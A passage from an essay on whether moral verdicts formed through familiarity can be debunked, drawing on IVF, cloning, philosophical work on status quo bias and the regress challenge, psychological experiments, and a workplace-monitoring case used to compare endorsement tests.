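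Both tests also concern only whether a change would have good consequences. Kass says that cloning is primarily a question of what human procreation means and cannot be reduced to benefits and harms. A person who objects to IVF because clinics discard embryos may likewise think that discarding them is wrong whatever the consequences. Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that opponents of a change can meet the test's burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlooked.

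### Attachment to what exists

Some philosophers deny that favouring the status quo is always a mistake. G. A. Cohen, who worried that he had got his views from Oxford, thought that people have reason to keep valuable things even when they could replace them with something more valuable. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) distinguishes valuing a thing for how much value it has from valuing it as the particular thing it is, or because of one's relation to it. He adds that people should accept some things as given.

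Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses Cohen's principle to defend some cases of status quo bias as rational. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Even if the new children are just as good as the first, Job has reason to wish he had kept the first. Similarly, someone who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence might say that either change would damage a valuable existing way of life. Nebel calls this a partial rescue from the reversal test, because the reasons for the change may still be stronger.

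The principle protects only what is valuable. Suppose a genie offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road, with no accidents or expense. As Nebel observes, many people would say that Parliament has no reason to refuse merely because the British drive on the left now. The principle does not protect injustice or harm either, so nobody can use it to defend slavery on the ground that it exists. Nebel similarly holds that when people come to prefer their own subjugation, their preference is irrational because of what subjugation is like, not because they adapted to it.

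This means that the same principle could have counted against IVF in 1978 and in favour of it now. Kass could have appealed then to the established link between sex, marriage and having children, and people today can appeal to the clinics and the families that depend on them. These appeals don't contradict each other, because different things existed at the two times. But each works only if the thing it protects is valuable, and a person who thinks that IVF wrongs embryos will deny that anything in the clinics' work is worth preserving. We can use Cohen's principle to give weight to a practice that other reasons have already shown to be good, but not to decide whether we were right to accept the practice in the first place.

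*Against Conservatism About Value* objects that the principle is status quo bias turned into a theory. Nebel agrees that the two are closely connected, but thinks the principle explains why the bias is sometimes rational. Citing the bias as evidence against the principle would beg the question, just as citing the principle in favour of the bias would. Cases like Job's give the principle a little support, because most people would still think he had lost something after learning all about the psychology of status quo bias. But Job loved his children, and that may explain the intuition without appeal to any general reason to preserve what exists.

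Janhonen offers a different defence in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, suggesting that such inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. This may be true, but it is not much help in ethics because, as Street and Joyce argue, a disposition can help creatures survive without being any guide to what is right.

### If most moral beliefs came from exposure

If the debunker can discount both the woman's acceptance of IVF and her earlier objection to it, the same argument might apply to many other moral beliefs. Children absorb most of their moral beliefs from the people around them. Nearly everyone today condemns slavery, but many of them would probably have accepted it if they had grown up among slaveholders. If this dependence on upbringing were enough to make a belief unjustified, almost all moral beliefs would be unjustified, including the ones the debunker needs.

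The debunker could insist on the strict definition of habituation, which requires a reaction to weaken. The argument then doesn't apply to the condemnation of slavery, since nobody came to condemn slavery that way, but it also doesn't apply to the granddaughter who absorbed her acceptance of IVF. To include her, the debunker has to describe the fault more broadly, perhaps as absorbing a view without reflection, and that description also fits most people's condemnation of slavery. The difference between the two beliefs then has to lie in their other support. A person who absorbed the condemnation of slavery can go on to read what Frederick Douglass suffered. The granddaughter may have good reasons for accepting IVF too, but she has to find out whether she does.

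The philosopher Regina Rini argued in 2016 that debunkers cannot confine their doubts to chosen targets in this way. In *Moral Disturbances*, she explains the problem to Marshall using the example of someone who dismisses a moral judgment because it came from emotion. To defend the claim that emotion distorts moral judgment, the debunker has to give cases where it leads people to the wrong answer. The debunker's beliefs about which answers are wrong also have psychological causes, and showing that those causes are sound requires further moral beliefs, which have causes of their own. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had seen that psychological arguments against all of morality face this regress, and Rini argued that selective debunking faces it too.

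In the case of habituation, the regress begins when a debunker cites Sophia Auld to show that people can get used to a wrong. This assumes that slavery was wrong, a belief the debunker absorbed from other people. The debunker then has to show that those people were a good source. Any argument for that will use more moral beliefs, which the debunker also absorbed from somewhere.

Yeo (2020), in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, replies that debunkers can sometimes avoid relying on particular moral verdicts. Suppose we want to know whether a cat can recognise spiders. There is a spider in one of two boxes, red and green, and a ball of dust in the other, but we can't see which is which. The cat can see inside, and always pounces when it thinks it sees a spider. Over many trials it pounces on the red box half the time and on the green box the other half. If the contents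 haven't moved, we can conclude, without identifying a spider ourselves, that the cat is bad at recognising them.

The same reasoning applies to the experiments on repetition. If we assume only that reading about an act does not change how wrong it was, ratings that soften with repetition cannot be tracking the moral facts closely. But this counts equally against novelty aversion and habituation, because it doesn't show whether the earlier or the later rating is nearer the truth. The reasoning is also harder to apply to IVF than to headlines. Both the treatment and the evidence about its risks changed, so a person could have changed her verdict and been right both times.

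When debunkers do need particular moral verdicts, Yeo recommends ones without the fault in question. Yeo's main example is trolley problems, imaginary cases in which saving five people from a runaway trolley means killing one. In one version, people's answers depend on which other version they read first. But in an experiment, their judgments about pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley stayed the same in any order, so debunkers can rely on those. A critic of habituation can similarly use verdicts that persist after exposure, such as the condemnation of corporate misdeeds in Pillai and colleagues' experiment.

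Yeo also argues that a regress would weaken a debunking argument without destroying it. Suppose that some new evidence raises our justification for the reliability premise by an amount *x*. This lowers our justification for the target belief by *Dx*, where *D* is the strength of the debunking argument. The target resembles the beliefs that support the premise, so some of the doubt spreads to them, in a proportion *S*. They support the premise with strength *B*, so the premise loses some of what it gained. The net gain is

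*x* − *DSBx* = *x*(1 − *DSB*).

All three strengths lie between 0 and 1. If *D* is 0.5, *S* is 0.7 and *B* is 1, the premise keeps 65% of its gain. The gain disappears only if all three strengths are at their maximum, which would mean that the doubt about the target applies in full to the debunker's supporting beliefs. Our belief that slavery is wrong is not nearly similar enough to a vague comfort with IVF for that.

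Optometrists face a regress too, since they rely on their own eyesight to check other people's, but nobody thinks they should stop unless, say, they are drunk. Yeo tentatively proposes that debunking succeeds when the beliefs we rely on are better justified than the belief we are attacking, and are also sufficiently justified in absolute terms. By this standard, an argument about whether familiarity is a good guide can use the wrongness of slavery as a premise, but not the claim that people were wrong to object to IVF, which is no better justified than the verdicts under examination.

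### Deciding without either reaction

Once the woman discounts both her old objection and her present comfort, she has to rely on her other evidence. There is plenty of evidence about the children's health. If she worries about embryos, she needs a view about what embryos are owed, and she can test that view on other cases. She can ask whether it troubles her when embryos die in ordinary conception, and whether it matters that in a clinic somebody decides to discard them.

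Part of a case against a technology can remain when its author's repugnance is set aside, as Kass's case against cloning shows. Scientists transferred 277 adult nuclei into sheep eggs and implanted 29 embryos to produce one live lamb, Dolly. Kass argues that with results like these, any attempt to clone a human would be an unethical experiment on the resulting child. A person who feels no horror at cloning can accept this argument. But it has to rest on how bad the animal results are, because a ban on all unknown risks to a future child would also have prevented the birth of Louise Brown. If cloning became safe in animals, the argument would lose most of its force.

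Kass has other objections that would remain. A cloned child would have the genes of somebody who had already lived, and people might always compare the two. Kass also argues that choosing a child's entire genetic make-up would turn having children into a kind of manufacture and give parents too much power over their children. People can argue about these claims and partly investigate them. The claims also apply to some degree to parents who select among IVF embryos, so anyone who accepts that practice but rejects cloning needs to explain the difference.

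If the reasons on both sides are evenly balanced, each side may claim the benefit of the doubt. Kass puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss repugnance, and Bostrom and Ord put it on those who oppose change in either direction. A person who has discounted both reactions needs another way to choose, and one option is to compare how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that a practice is wrong, *H* the harm of permitting it if it is wrong, and *L* the loss from banning it if it is acceptable. If those are the only things at stake, a ban is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. If *p* is 0.5, the choice depends on which mistake would be worse. If *p* is 0.2, a ban is better only if wrongly permitting the practice would be more than four times as bad as wrongly banning it.

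## Do people give up a verdict when told it came from familiarity?

Someone who finds out that she accepts IVF only because she got used to it should set her comfort aside and look at her other evidence. As of 2026, though, no published study appears to have tested whether people give up a moral verdict after being told that it came from familiarity.

A fair amount of indirect evidence suggests that simply telling people "you got used to it" would change few verdicts and might even reassure some people. Psychologists have asked people how an explanation of a belief should affect confidence in it, and have tested whether reasoning, arguments or a full debriefing can undo an influence on judgment. But each of these studies differs from the case of IVF in some important way.

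### Michael's brain scan

The closest work is *When and why people think beliefs are "debunked" by scientific explanations* (Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo, 2020), which reports five experiments with American participants. In the first, 173 people read about Michael, who states one of his beliefs during a brain scan. He learns that a certain region of his brain was active at that moment, and later reads about the region in a reliable textbook. Some participants read that beliefs accompanied by this activity are usually correct, and others that they are usually incorrect. A third group read only that the region is active when people express beliefs on that subject.

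Participants then rated how this should affect Michael's belief, from −3 (much more confident that it is false) to 3 (much more confident that it is true). The average rating was 1.36 when the activity was associated with true beliefs, −0.40 when it was associated with false ones, and 0.83 in the neutral case. The neutral result is odd, because a believer who learns that part of his brain is active when he thinks about God has learned nothing about whether God exists.

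Michael's belief was scientific, religious or moral, depending on the participant. The moral beliefs were that killing an innocent person is wrong and that killing animals for food is wrong. When the activity was associated with false beliefs, participants thought Michael should lose confidence in his scientific and religious beliefs but not in his moral ones.

If people exempt moral beliefs from debunking, they will probably not give up a habituated verdict either. But the evidence for an exemption is weak, and the apparent exception may be due to chance. Only 58 people read the version about false beliefs, and each judged one of six beliefs, so about 19 would have judged a moral one. *Because the Brain Agrees* (Plunkett, Lombrozo and Buchak, 2014), apparently an earlier account of the same experiment, reports no significant sign that the effect of the textbook depended on the subject of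 the belief.

Participants may also have had a good reason for their response. Michael has plenty of reasons to think it wrong to kill innocent people, regardless of what his brain was doing when he said so. Participants might respond differently to a verdict based only on familiarity. Both moral beliefs also condemned something, whereas the woman's verdict accepts IVF. People may be more reluctant to relax a prohibition on killing than to reconsider something they have come to permit.

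The small drop in confidence is discouraging for debunkers. If beliefs that come with a certain brain activity are usually false, Michael has some reason to think his belief is false. A debunker of habituation claims only that a verdict's familiarity doesn't indicate whether it is true or false. If people lower their confidence by only 0.40 when a textbook links a belief to error, they may barely react to this weaker claim.

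### Why "normal" is reassuring

Plunkett and colleagues suspected that the neutral version had reassured people because it sounded as if Michael's brain was working properly. In their second experiment, they told 107 people that the brain region was working either normally or abnormally, and that its activity was unrelated to whether the belief was true. Participants still thought Michael should become more confident if the region was working normally, but that his confidence should stay about the same if it was working abnormally.

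The third experiment, with 258 people, also used other kinds of explanation. Michael might read that people with a normal version of some gene were more likely to share his belief, or that people with a mutated version were. Other explanations cited his way of processing words or his childhood attachment to his parents. Again, only the normal explanations raised confidence.

A process can be normal because most people have it or because it is working as it should. To separate these meanings, the fourth experiment had 196 participants read about a pattern of brain activity associated with belief in God. Some read that a large majority of people had it, and others that only a minority did. Independently, some read that a brain system was doing what it had evolved to do, and others that the system had a defect. Reading that the system was working properly raised confidence and reading that it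 had a defect lowered it, but how common the activity was said to be made no detectable difference.

| What Michael learned about the process | Experiment | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| It goes with true beliefs | 1 | +1.36 |
| It goes with beliefs on this subject | 1 | +0.83 |
| It goes with false beliefs | 1 | −0.40 |
| It is normal and has no connection with truth | 2 | +0.75 |
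| It is abnormal and has no connection with truth | 2 | −0.06 (no reliable change) |
| It is normal (brain, genes, thinking or childhood) | 3 | +0.34 |
| It is abnormal (brain, genes, thinking or childhood) | 3 | −0.17 (no reliable change) |
| It is doing what it evolved to do | 4 | +0.39 |
| It is defective | 4 | −0.45 |

The second experiment is the most troubling for a debunker, because its participants read something close to the reliability premise and still found a normal process reassuring. In their defence, they read only that the brain activity accompanied Michael's belief, not that it had produced the belief. A debunker would have to say that familiarity produced the woman's acceptance of IVF, and people might take that more seriously.

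Plunkett and colleagues conclude that people treat proper functioning as a sign that a process leads to the truth. This assumption is doubtful in ethics, for the reasons Street and Joyce give.

None of the participants read about familiarity, so this paragraph is an inference. Every healthy person gets used to things. If people respond to being told "You got used to it" as they did to Michael's normally working brain, it may make them more confident in their verdict, or at least leave it unchanged. Adding that nearly everyone gets used to new technologies would probably make little difference, since commonness had no detectable effect.

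The wording may matter a good deal. "You have become desensitised" describes habituation but makes it sound like damage. In a further experiment, Plunkett and colleagues referred to "mini-seizures" without calling them abnormal, and confidence fell for some beliefs but not for others. So a debunker might persuade more people by describing habituation as a numbing of the moral sense. That would be a rather dubious success, since someone who gives up her verdict because "desensitised" sounds like an illness has not followed the argument against habituation, which does not depend on its being a malfunction.

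Many people may not follow a debunking argument. In the fourth experiment, 189 people got at least one comprehension question wrong, almost as many as the 196 whose answers the researchers used, though the main results were the same with everyone included. These people were paid to read short passages and had only just read them. A newspaper reader who comes across a debunking argument about IVF is unlikely to read it more carefully.

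### When the belief is one's own

Besides advising Michael, participants in the third experiment imagined that the explanation was true and said how they would revise their own belief. Those who agreed with Michael said a normal explanation would make them more confident, but an abnormal one would not. Those who disagreed with him said they would gain more confidence in their own view if the explanation of his was abnormal. These are predictions, and people may be wrong about how they would react to a real discovery about themselves.

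The fifth experiment tested whether people accept such explanations. Its 539 participants read that scientists had linked either belief in God or atheism to normal or abnormal brain activity. They answered questions such as whether they would accept the finding, whether schools should teach it in science classes, and whether another team should repeat it first. Atheists trusted the finding less when it linked atheism to abnormal brain activity than when it linked atheism to normal activity. When the finding was about belief in God, they trusted the abnormal explanation more. Religious believers' answers leaned the same way, but the differences were small enough to be chance.

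Plunkett and colleagues interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which people look for faults in a finding because it threatens their beliefs. That may be right, but some of this resistance could be reasonable. An atheist who remembers being convinced by an argument has evidence that seizures don't explain her atheism, and she is entitled to ask for a replication. The woman who accepts IVF is in a similar position if she remembers reading Robertson on reproductive autonomy. She could also correctly point out that there is little evidence that familiarity alone has led anyone to accept IVF. A researcher needs to know whether people had grounds to reject a debunking explanation before calling them stubborn.

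### Telling people to use reason

Another approach is to change how people judge without telling them where their judgments come from. In Effron's research, instructing people to judge by reason removed the moral repetition effect. This suggests that people can keep familiarity from softening their judgments, at least when asked beforehand.

An earlier experiment by Effron and Raj gave a less clear result. They showed 761 people six false headlines four times each, then asked them to rate how ethical it would be to publish those headlines and some new ones. Half were told to answer quickly, on their first instinct. The other half had to think hard, ignore gut feelings and type two reasons before each rating. Among people judging by instinct, condemnation was 68.23 out of 100 for new headlines and 65.38 for familiar ones. Among people giving reasons, it was 71.56 and 70.11. Familiarity had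 about half as much effect on the people who gave reasons, but this difference in effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057, on a test that counted only a difference in the predicted direction). It became significant when Effron and Raj left out the 5.5% of responses in which participants had mistaken a headline for a true one. They concluded that they had too little evidence to say that deliberation weakens the effect of familiarity.

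The experiment may have been too small. According to the paper's own calculation, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.92 points between the groups, but the observed difference was only 1.39. The instructions in Effron's later work contrasted reason with emotion, while this experiment asked people to type reasons. That might not have the same effect, since a person can easily find reasons for whatever she already feels.

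Deliberation also raised condemnation of all the headlines, regardless of familiarity, by about 4 points, which was more than repetition lowered it in either group. *Moral deliberation reduces people's intentions to share headlines* reports a similar result from five experiments with 2,509 social media users, who became less willing to share fake news after listing reasons why sharing it would be ethical or unethical. According to PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, thinking about reasons also made people in three experiments more opposed to harmful actions and more supportive of actions that prevented harm. So if the woman thinks hard about IVF and changes her mind, she may have noticed a harm or benefit she had overlooked, without correcting for familiarity.

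When people start evaluating a claim may also matter. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* compared people who rated how truthful headlines were when they first saw them with people who rated how interesting they were. Prior exposure made headlines seem accurate to a lesser degree among those who had first rated their truthfulness. The study tested belief, not moral judgment, but if the same holds for morals, a warning about familiarity would have been most effective for the woman in 1978.

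### An argument about disgust

One experiment gave people a debunking argument about a moral reaction, although it concerned disgust, not familiarity. Psychologists have long used a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who have protected sex. Many people condemn them, and still do after admitting that they cannot say why. Researchers call this moral dumbfounding, and some take it as evidence that moral judgments come from feelings rather than reasons. If that were true of most moral judgments, telling people that their reasons were bad would have little effect, because their judgments would not depend on those reasons.

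That interpretation is disputed. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, re-examined the story critically, and Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, argue that reasons can explain what looks like dumbfounding. For example, a reader may doubt the story's premise that a sexual relationship between siblings would do no harm. She would then have a reason for her verdict even if she could not state it well under questioning.

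In 2012 the psychologists Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene gave people a similar story with either a weak or a strong argument in the couple's defence. The weak argument was that their lovemaking added to the love in the world. The strong one was that humans evolved to feel disgust at incest because children of close relatives often have genetic disorders, so when siblings use contraception, disgust is no reason to think that what they did was wrong. This is a debunking argument, though it also contains an ordinary reason to defend the couple, which is that no child could suffer.

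According to Sykora's *Reflektovani a usuzovani v moralnim rozhodovani*, the 142 participants came from a Harvard study pool. Some rated the siblings' behaviour immediately and others had two minutes to think first. Only those who had time to think found the behaviour more acceptable after the strong argument than after the weak one. This would encourage debunkers, because it suggests that people will revise even a strong moral reaction if they have a little time to consider where it came from.

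*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two larger replications with Czech students, neither of which reproduced the result. In the first, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to think affected how acceptable they found the incest. In the second, with 717, the strong argument had a very small advantage, which was no larger among students who had time to think. The 2012 paper also reported that people answered moral dilemmas differently after a test that encourages reflection. FORRT's replication database entry, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, lists two failed replications of the paper, at least one of which repeated the experiment with that test.

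The Czech students all read some argument in defence of the siblings, so these comparisons do not establish whether reading an argument had more effect than reading none. They do suggest that a good explanation of where disgust comes from changes people's verdicts hardly more than a silly remark about love. Some people may be more open to such arguments than others. *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* (2014) reports a correlation between people's tendency to reflect and how they moralise incest, but reflective people may also differ from others in other ways.

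People are hard to persuade about incest because nearly everyone condemns it strongly. A person's acceptance of IVF may be weaker, especially if it rests only on a lack of unease. But giving it up would mean disapproving of friends' children, or at least of how they were conceived, which could make her more reluctant to do so.

### Rainy days and pictures seen before

There is better evidence that people can discount a feeling when they know where it came from. In 1983 the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people telephoned on rainy days were less satisfied with their lives than people telephoned on sunny days. But the difference disappeared if the interviewer first asked about the weather. Schwarz and Clore inferred that people consult their mood when they judge their lives, but stop when they notice that it comes from the rain.

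If the woman relies on her comfort when she judges IVF, telling her that the comfort comes from familiarity might have the same effect. However, the weather study's premise that rain lowers people's life satisfaction is now in doubt. In 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless examined answers from more than a million Americans and found no consistent relation between the day's weather and life satisfaction. If rain doesn't lower satisfaction, there was no effect for the interviewers to correct by asking about the weather.

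In experiments published in 1992, Robert Bornstein and Paul D'Agostino showed people pictures and shapes either for half a second or for five thousandths of a second, too briefly to recognise them later. Repeated exposure increased liking more when people had not consciously seen the pictures. They proposed that a familiar picture is easy to process, and that people mistake this ease for liking unless they know they have seen the picture before. In a later study, they told some participants that they had already seen the pictures, and those participants liked them less.

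This comes closest to showing that the effect of familiarity shrinks when people are told about it. It also helps explain why people would not notice the influence unaided. *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* notes that exposure reliably makes people rate things more favourably even if they do not recognise them. But unlike people making moral verdicts, the participants had no reasons for liking one shape more than another and nothing to lose by changing their ratings. The woman also knows that she has been hearing about IVF for decades. If awareness of exposure were enough to remove its influence, it should have removed hers already. She may not know that the exposure changed her verdict, and Bornstein and D'Agostino did not study whether people withdraw a moral verdict when they learn this.

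### Impressions that outlast their evidence

People can hold on to an impression after its source has been discredited. In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told each person, at random, that they had got 24, 17 or 10 out of 25 right, then explained that the score was invented. Even so, people who had been given a high score still rated their own ability at the task higher than people who had been given a low score did.

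A likely reason is that people had already explained their scores to themselves. Someone who seems to be good at recognising real notes may remember that she has always been sensitive to other people's feelings. She still has that explanation after the score is discredited, and it makes the ability seem real. A person who has accepted IVF for forty years would have had far more time to collect such support than the few minutes between the score and the debriefing. Some of that support may be good evidence, whereas Ross and colleagues knew that their scores were not.

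They also tried a fuller debriefing that, besides revealing that the scores were false, described how impressions outlast the evidence for them and warned participants that this could happen to them. This largely removed the participants' mistaken views of their own ability. The result suggests that telling people "you got used to it" is not enough. They may also need to hear how familiarity affects judgment and why their verdict may feel well founded even if it is not.

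Familiarity may make a belief harder to correct. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, a review of psychological research, describes evidence that people keep believing false claims after a correction partly because the claims are familiar. If something similar happens with moral verdicts, debunkers have a problem, because each discussion of whether people accept IVF only because it is familiar makes IVF a little more familiar.

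### How to test it directly

A direct test has to begin by producing a habituated verdict, since otherwise the researchers cannot truthfully tell participants that familiarity influenced them. Invented fertility treatments with matching risks and benefits would again serve, provided that they divide people, since a small shift changes only close verdicts. The procedure might then run as follows:

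1. Half of the participants rate how wrong each treatment is, from 0 to 100. The other half skip this step.
2. For several weeks, everyone receives short text messages about some of the treatments, which the researchers choose at random for each person. The messages repeat the same description and add nothing about safety or popularity.
3. All participants rate all the treatments.
4. Each participant reads one of five passages, and everyone rates the treatments again.
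5. A month later, without any reminder of the passage, they rate the treatments once more.

Some people give no first rating because a recorded judgment can affect later ones. *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* lists several possible reasons, including a tendency to stick with an earlier decision and to adjust too little from a starting estimate. If people who gave a first rating change less after the passage than people who did not, then having recorded a rating explains part of their apparent reluctance to give up the verdict.

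The five passages would separate the possibilities that the existing studies leave open.

| Group | What participants read | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A passage of the same length on an unrelated topic | Measures changes that would happen anyway |
| Familiarity | They received repeated messages about some treatments, and repetition tends to make people object less | Tests the plain explanation |
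| Familiarity and unreliability | The same, and this happens whether or not a treatment is acceptable | Tests whether people respond to the reliability premise |
| Desensitisation | The same facts as the familiarity group, described as a dulling of moral feeling | Tests whether the suggestion of a defect matters |
| New evidence | A report that the treatments harm children | Checks that the verdicts can change at all |

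The researchers would need to tell participants at the end that the treatments and the report of harm were invented. They should also confirm in step 3 that the messages softened people's judgments. Otherwise, the passages about familiarity would be false and there would be no habituated verdict to give up.

Ratings could rise after the passages because participants guess what the researchers want, or because any talk of bias makes them cautious. Ratings of the treatments that participants had not read about in the messages help rule out both explanations. Suppose participants rate the familiar treatments at 46 and the others at 50 before the passage. The table shows four possible results, with invented numbers.

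| How people respond to the explanation | Familiar treatments | Other treatments |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | 46 | 50 |
| They discount familiarity | 50 | 50 |
| They become stricter about everything | 50 | 54 |
| It reassures them | 43 | 50 |

Only people who discount familiarity close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar treatments. A researcher who measured only the familiar treatments would see a rise from 46 to 50 in two of the four cases, and could easily mistake general caution for a response to the argument.

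*Debunking Moral Beliefs* explains that the proper response to a debunking argument is to withhold judgment. A rating of wrongness alone doesn't show whether someone has done this, because a person who rates a treatment at 50 may think it is a borderline case or may no longer know whether it is wrong. Participants should therefore be able to answer "I can't tell" and should say how confident they are. They should also say whether they believe their verdict came from familiarity, and why, so that the researchers can distinguish people who reject this explanation from people who accept it but keep their verdict.

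The effects would be small, so the test would have to be large. Suppose that repetition lowers condemnation by 2.84 points, as it did for people judging by instinct in Effron and Raj's experiment, and that an explanation halves this. The difference between two groups is then 1.42 points. Effron and Raj needed 761 people in two groups for an 80% chance of detecting 1.92 points, and the number required grows with the inverse square of the difference. Two groups would need about

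761 × (1.92 / 1.42)² ≈ 1,390 people,

or roughly 700 each, which makes 3,500 for all five groups. The calculation assumes that the ratings vary about as much as theirs did, and it makes no allowance for people who drop out before the last step. If the explanation removed the whole effect, about 350 people would be enough for a comparison of two groups.

The final rating matters because a change made in front of an experimenter may not last. People could forget the explanation while the dulled reaction remains, and drift back to their earlier verdict. The effect of the messages might also wear off within a month, which would close the gap even if nobody had accepted the explanation. Comparing each group with the one that read about an unrelated topic would distinguish a lasting effect of the explanation from the messages wearing off.

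A verdict formed over a few weeks of text messages still lacks the arguments, friendships and memories that surround one held for forty years. The researchers could approximate these by asking a random half of each group to write down, before hearing the explanation, why they hold their view of each treatment. If they respond like Ross and colleagues' participants, those who wrote down reasons should find it harder to give up the verdict.

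## Would keeping the verdict after learning its origin vindicate it?

Some participants in such an experiment would presumably accept that their verdict came from habituation and keep it anyway. Several philosophers have proposed endorsement tests, which judge an attitude partly by whether the person would keep it after learning how it arose. If one of these tests is sound, a woman who knows that she came to accept IVF through familiarity, and still accepts it, may have answered the debunker.

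Some of the tests concern power, and nobody forced the woman to live with IVF. A workplace makes it easier to compare them.

### A case of workplace monitoring

Martin handles insurance claims. Ten years ago his employer installed software that records his keystrokes, photographs his screen every five minutes and sends his manager a daily score. Martin found it degrading and told a colleague that he dreaded becoming someone who didn't mind. But he needed the job, and the firm would have dismissed anyone who refused. The software has not changed. Nobody has given him an argument for it, and he has never asked what happens to the pictures. He now hardly notices it and says there is nothing wrong with it.

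So the causal premise is true of Martin by stipulation. Suppose somebody convinces him of this, and after thinking it over he says he still has no objection.

### Motives and power

In a chapter of the anthology *Ideology* (Eagleton, 1994), the philosopher Raymond Geuss asks what makes an ideology a delusion. He uses "ideology" to mean a set of beliefs, attitudes and habits that deserves criticism for one of three reasons: it contains false beliefs, it does harm (for example by propping up oppression), or it has a tainted origin. Criticism of origins is the hardest to defend, because it risks committing the genetic fallacy. Geuss suggests that it could work if people hold the ideology for motives they could not acknowledge. If they had to acknowledge those motives, they would see that they had no reason to accept the ideology. They are deluded in the sense that they can keep it only while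 they don't know, or are mistaken about, why they hold it.

Losing enthusiasm for a verdict after learning its origin is not enough to debunk it. Geuss imagines someone who cultivates a virtuous habit for narcissistic reasons he does not admit to himself. If he discovers the motive, he may stop cultivating the habit, but it may still be the right one, and he may still recognise that it is.

Martin seems to pass the test, because he has learned why he accepts the monitoring and he still accepts it. But getting used to something isn't a motive, so the test may not apply to him. Geuss wonders whether the analysis extends to other kinds of causal history, and whether there are real cases in which people's only motive for a belief is one they could not acknowledge. Martin may also have a hidden motive, which is to avoid the humiliation of concluding that he had put up with an indignity for ten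 years. Telling him about habituation does not reveal that motive.

Geuss allows that people may keep an outlook only because they don't know its effects. The software's effect on his feelings had not troubled Martin, but he might object to the software if he found out that his and his colleagues' calm had let the firm raise its targets year after year without resistance.

The survey *Theories of Ideology* describes one of Geuss's three criticisms a little differently, as the charge that people formed or accepted their beliefs through a defective process. This charge fits Martin much better. But it is the same as the reliability premise, and Martin's saying he is happy to keep his verdict does not answer it.

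Bernard Williams takes it as an axiom that the power to coerce people cannot by itself justify coercing them (*In the Beginning Was the Deed*, 2005). His critical theory principle builds on this axiom. It says that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power does not count if that same power produced their acceptance. Without such a principle, a ruler could become legitimate by drilling his subjects until they approved of him.

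Williams was writing about states, and a firm's power to dismiss an employee is a milder kind of coercion than a state's power to imprison someone. Aytac (2022) argues in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* that the principle is in tension with Williams's aim of drawing political norms only from practices inherent in political life, but an employee can use the principle without sharing that aim.

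The principle makes Martin's answer to the debunker irrelevant. The firm kept him at a monitored desk by threatening his job, and the years at that desk wore down his objection, so the firm cannot cite his acceptance in its defence. The monitoring could still be justified, perhaps because it prevents fraud and nothing gentler would, but the firm would have to show this.

As Williams admits, it is hard to decide what "produced by" should cover. The firm put Martin in front of the software, but nobody there tried to shape his opinions. John Mepham, in the same anthology as Geuss, argues that a ruling class produces ideas only in the sense that sleep produces dreams. On his view, ideas spread because they help people make sense of the conditions they live in, and a critic who looks for a propagandist is looking for the wrong cause. If the conditions a firm imposes count as an exercise of its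 power, the principle covers Martin. But then it may also cover his belief that fire drills are worthwhile, which he formed because the firm made him take part in them.

Elsewhere Williams restates the principle by asking whether the believers themselves would give up the belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. This version deals with the fire drill example. Schoolchildren are also compelled to learn mathematics, but their lessons show them how to check the answers, so they can discover the compulsion and rightly go on believing what they learned.

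### Alienation and exposure to the facts

Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes an early version of John Christman's conditions for a desire to be autonomous, or truly a person's own. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she attended to its development and did not resist it, or would not have resisted it if she had attended. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational.

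Christman later asked instead whether she would be alienated from the desire when she reflected on how it arose. She is alienated only if she both feels and judges that it cannot belong in an acceptable story of her life. This standard is fairly undemanding because, as the review *The Politics of Persons* explains, she need not be able to give up her commitments, and a life of deep, unquestioned commitments can be autonomous if sustained reflection would not alienate her from it.

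The two versions give different results for Martin. In his first year he dreaded no longer minding the monitoring, so he would have resisted if he had noticed his unease fading, and he fails the early version. Today he sees that unease as something people get over, so he passes the later version. Neither result settles whether the monitoring is acceptable, because a desire can be entirely a person's own and still be for something bad.

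Richard Brandt's test, which also concerns desires, counts a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind the relevant facts, without anyone preaching at him. Martin's therapist would have him dwell on what the software does, without telling him that privacy is precious. It has photographed a message to his doctor and an email to his wife about their debts, and his manager can open both. It has also caught a thief and cleared a colleague of a false accusation. If Martin still doesn't mind after repeatedly going over these facts, Brandt would call his willingness to work under the software rational.

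This is the only test that requires Martin to examine the monitoring itself. How he came to accept it is just one more fact for him to consider. But a person can be rationally willing to put up with something that is wrong, so even a clear pass wouldn't settle whether the monitoring is wrong.

### Where the tests disagree

Small changes to the story show which details affect the result of each test. The table uses Williams's principle as he first stated it, without the question to the believer.

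| What happens | Geuss | Williams | Christman, early | Christman, later | Brandt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original story | Passes | Discounted | Fails | Passes | Depends on the facts about the software |
| The staff own the firm and voted for the software, and Martin could easily have worked elsewhere | Passes | Not discounted | Fails | Passes | The same |
| He never dreaded the change, and deliberately trained himself to stop minding | Passes | Discounted, if he did it to keep his job | Passes | Passes | The same |
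| He is appalled to learn why he stopped minding | Fails, if he also finds no reason to keep the verdict | Discounted | Fails | Fails | The same, though he may now study those facts with more care |

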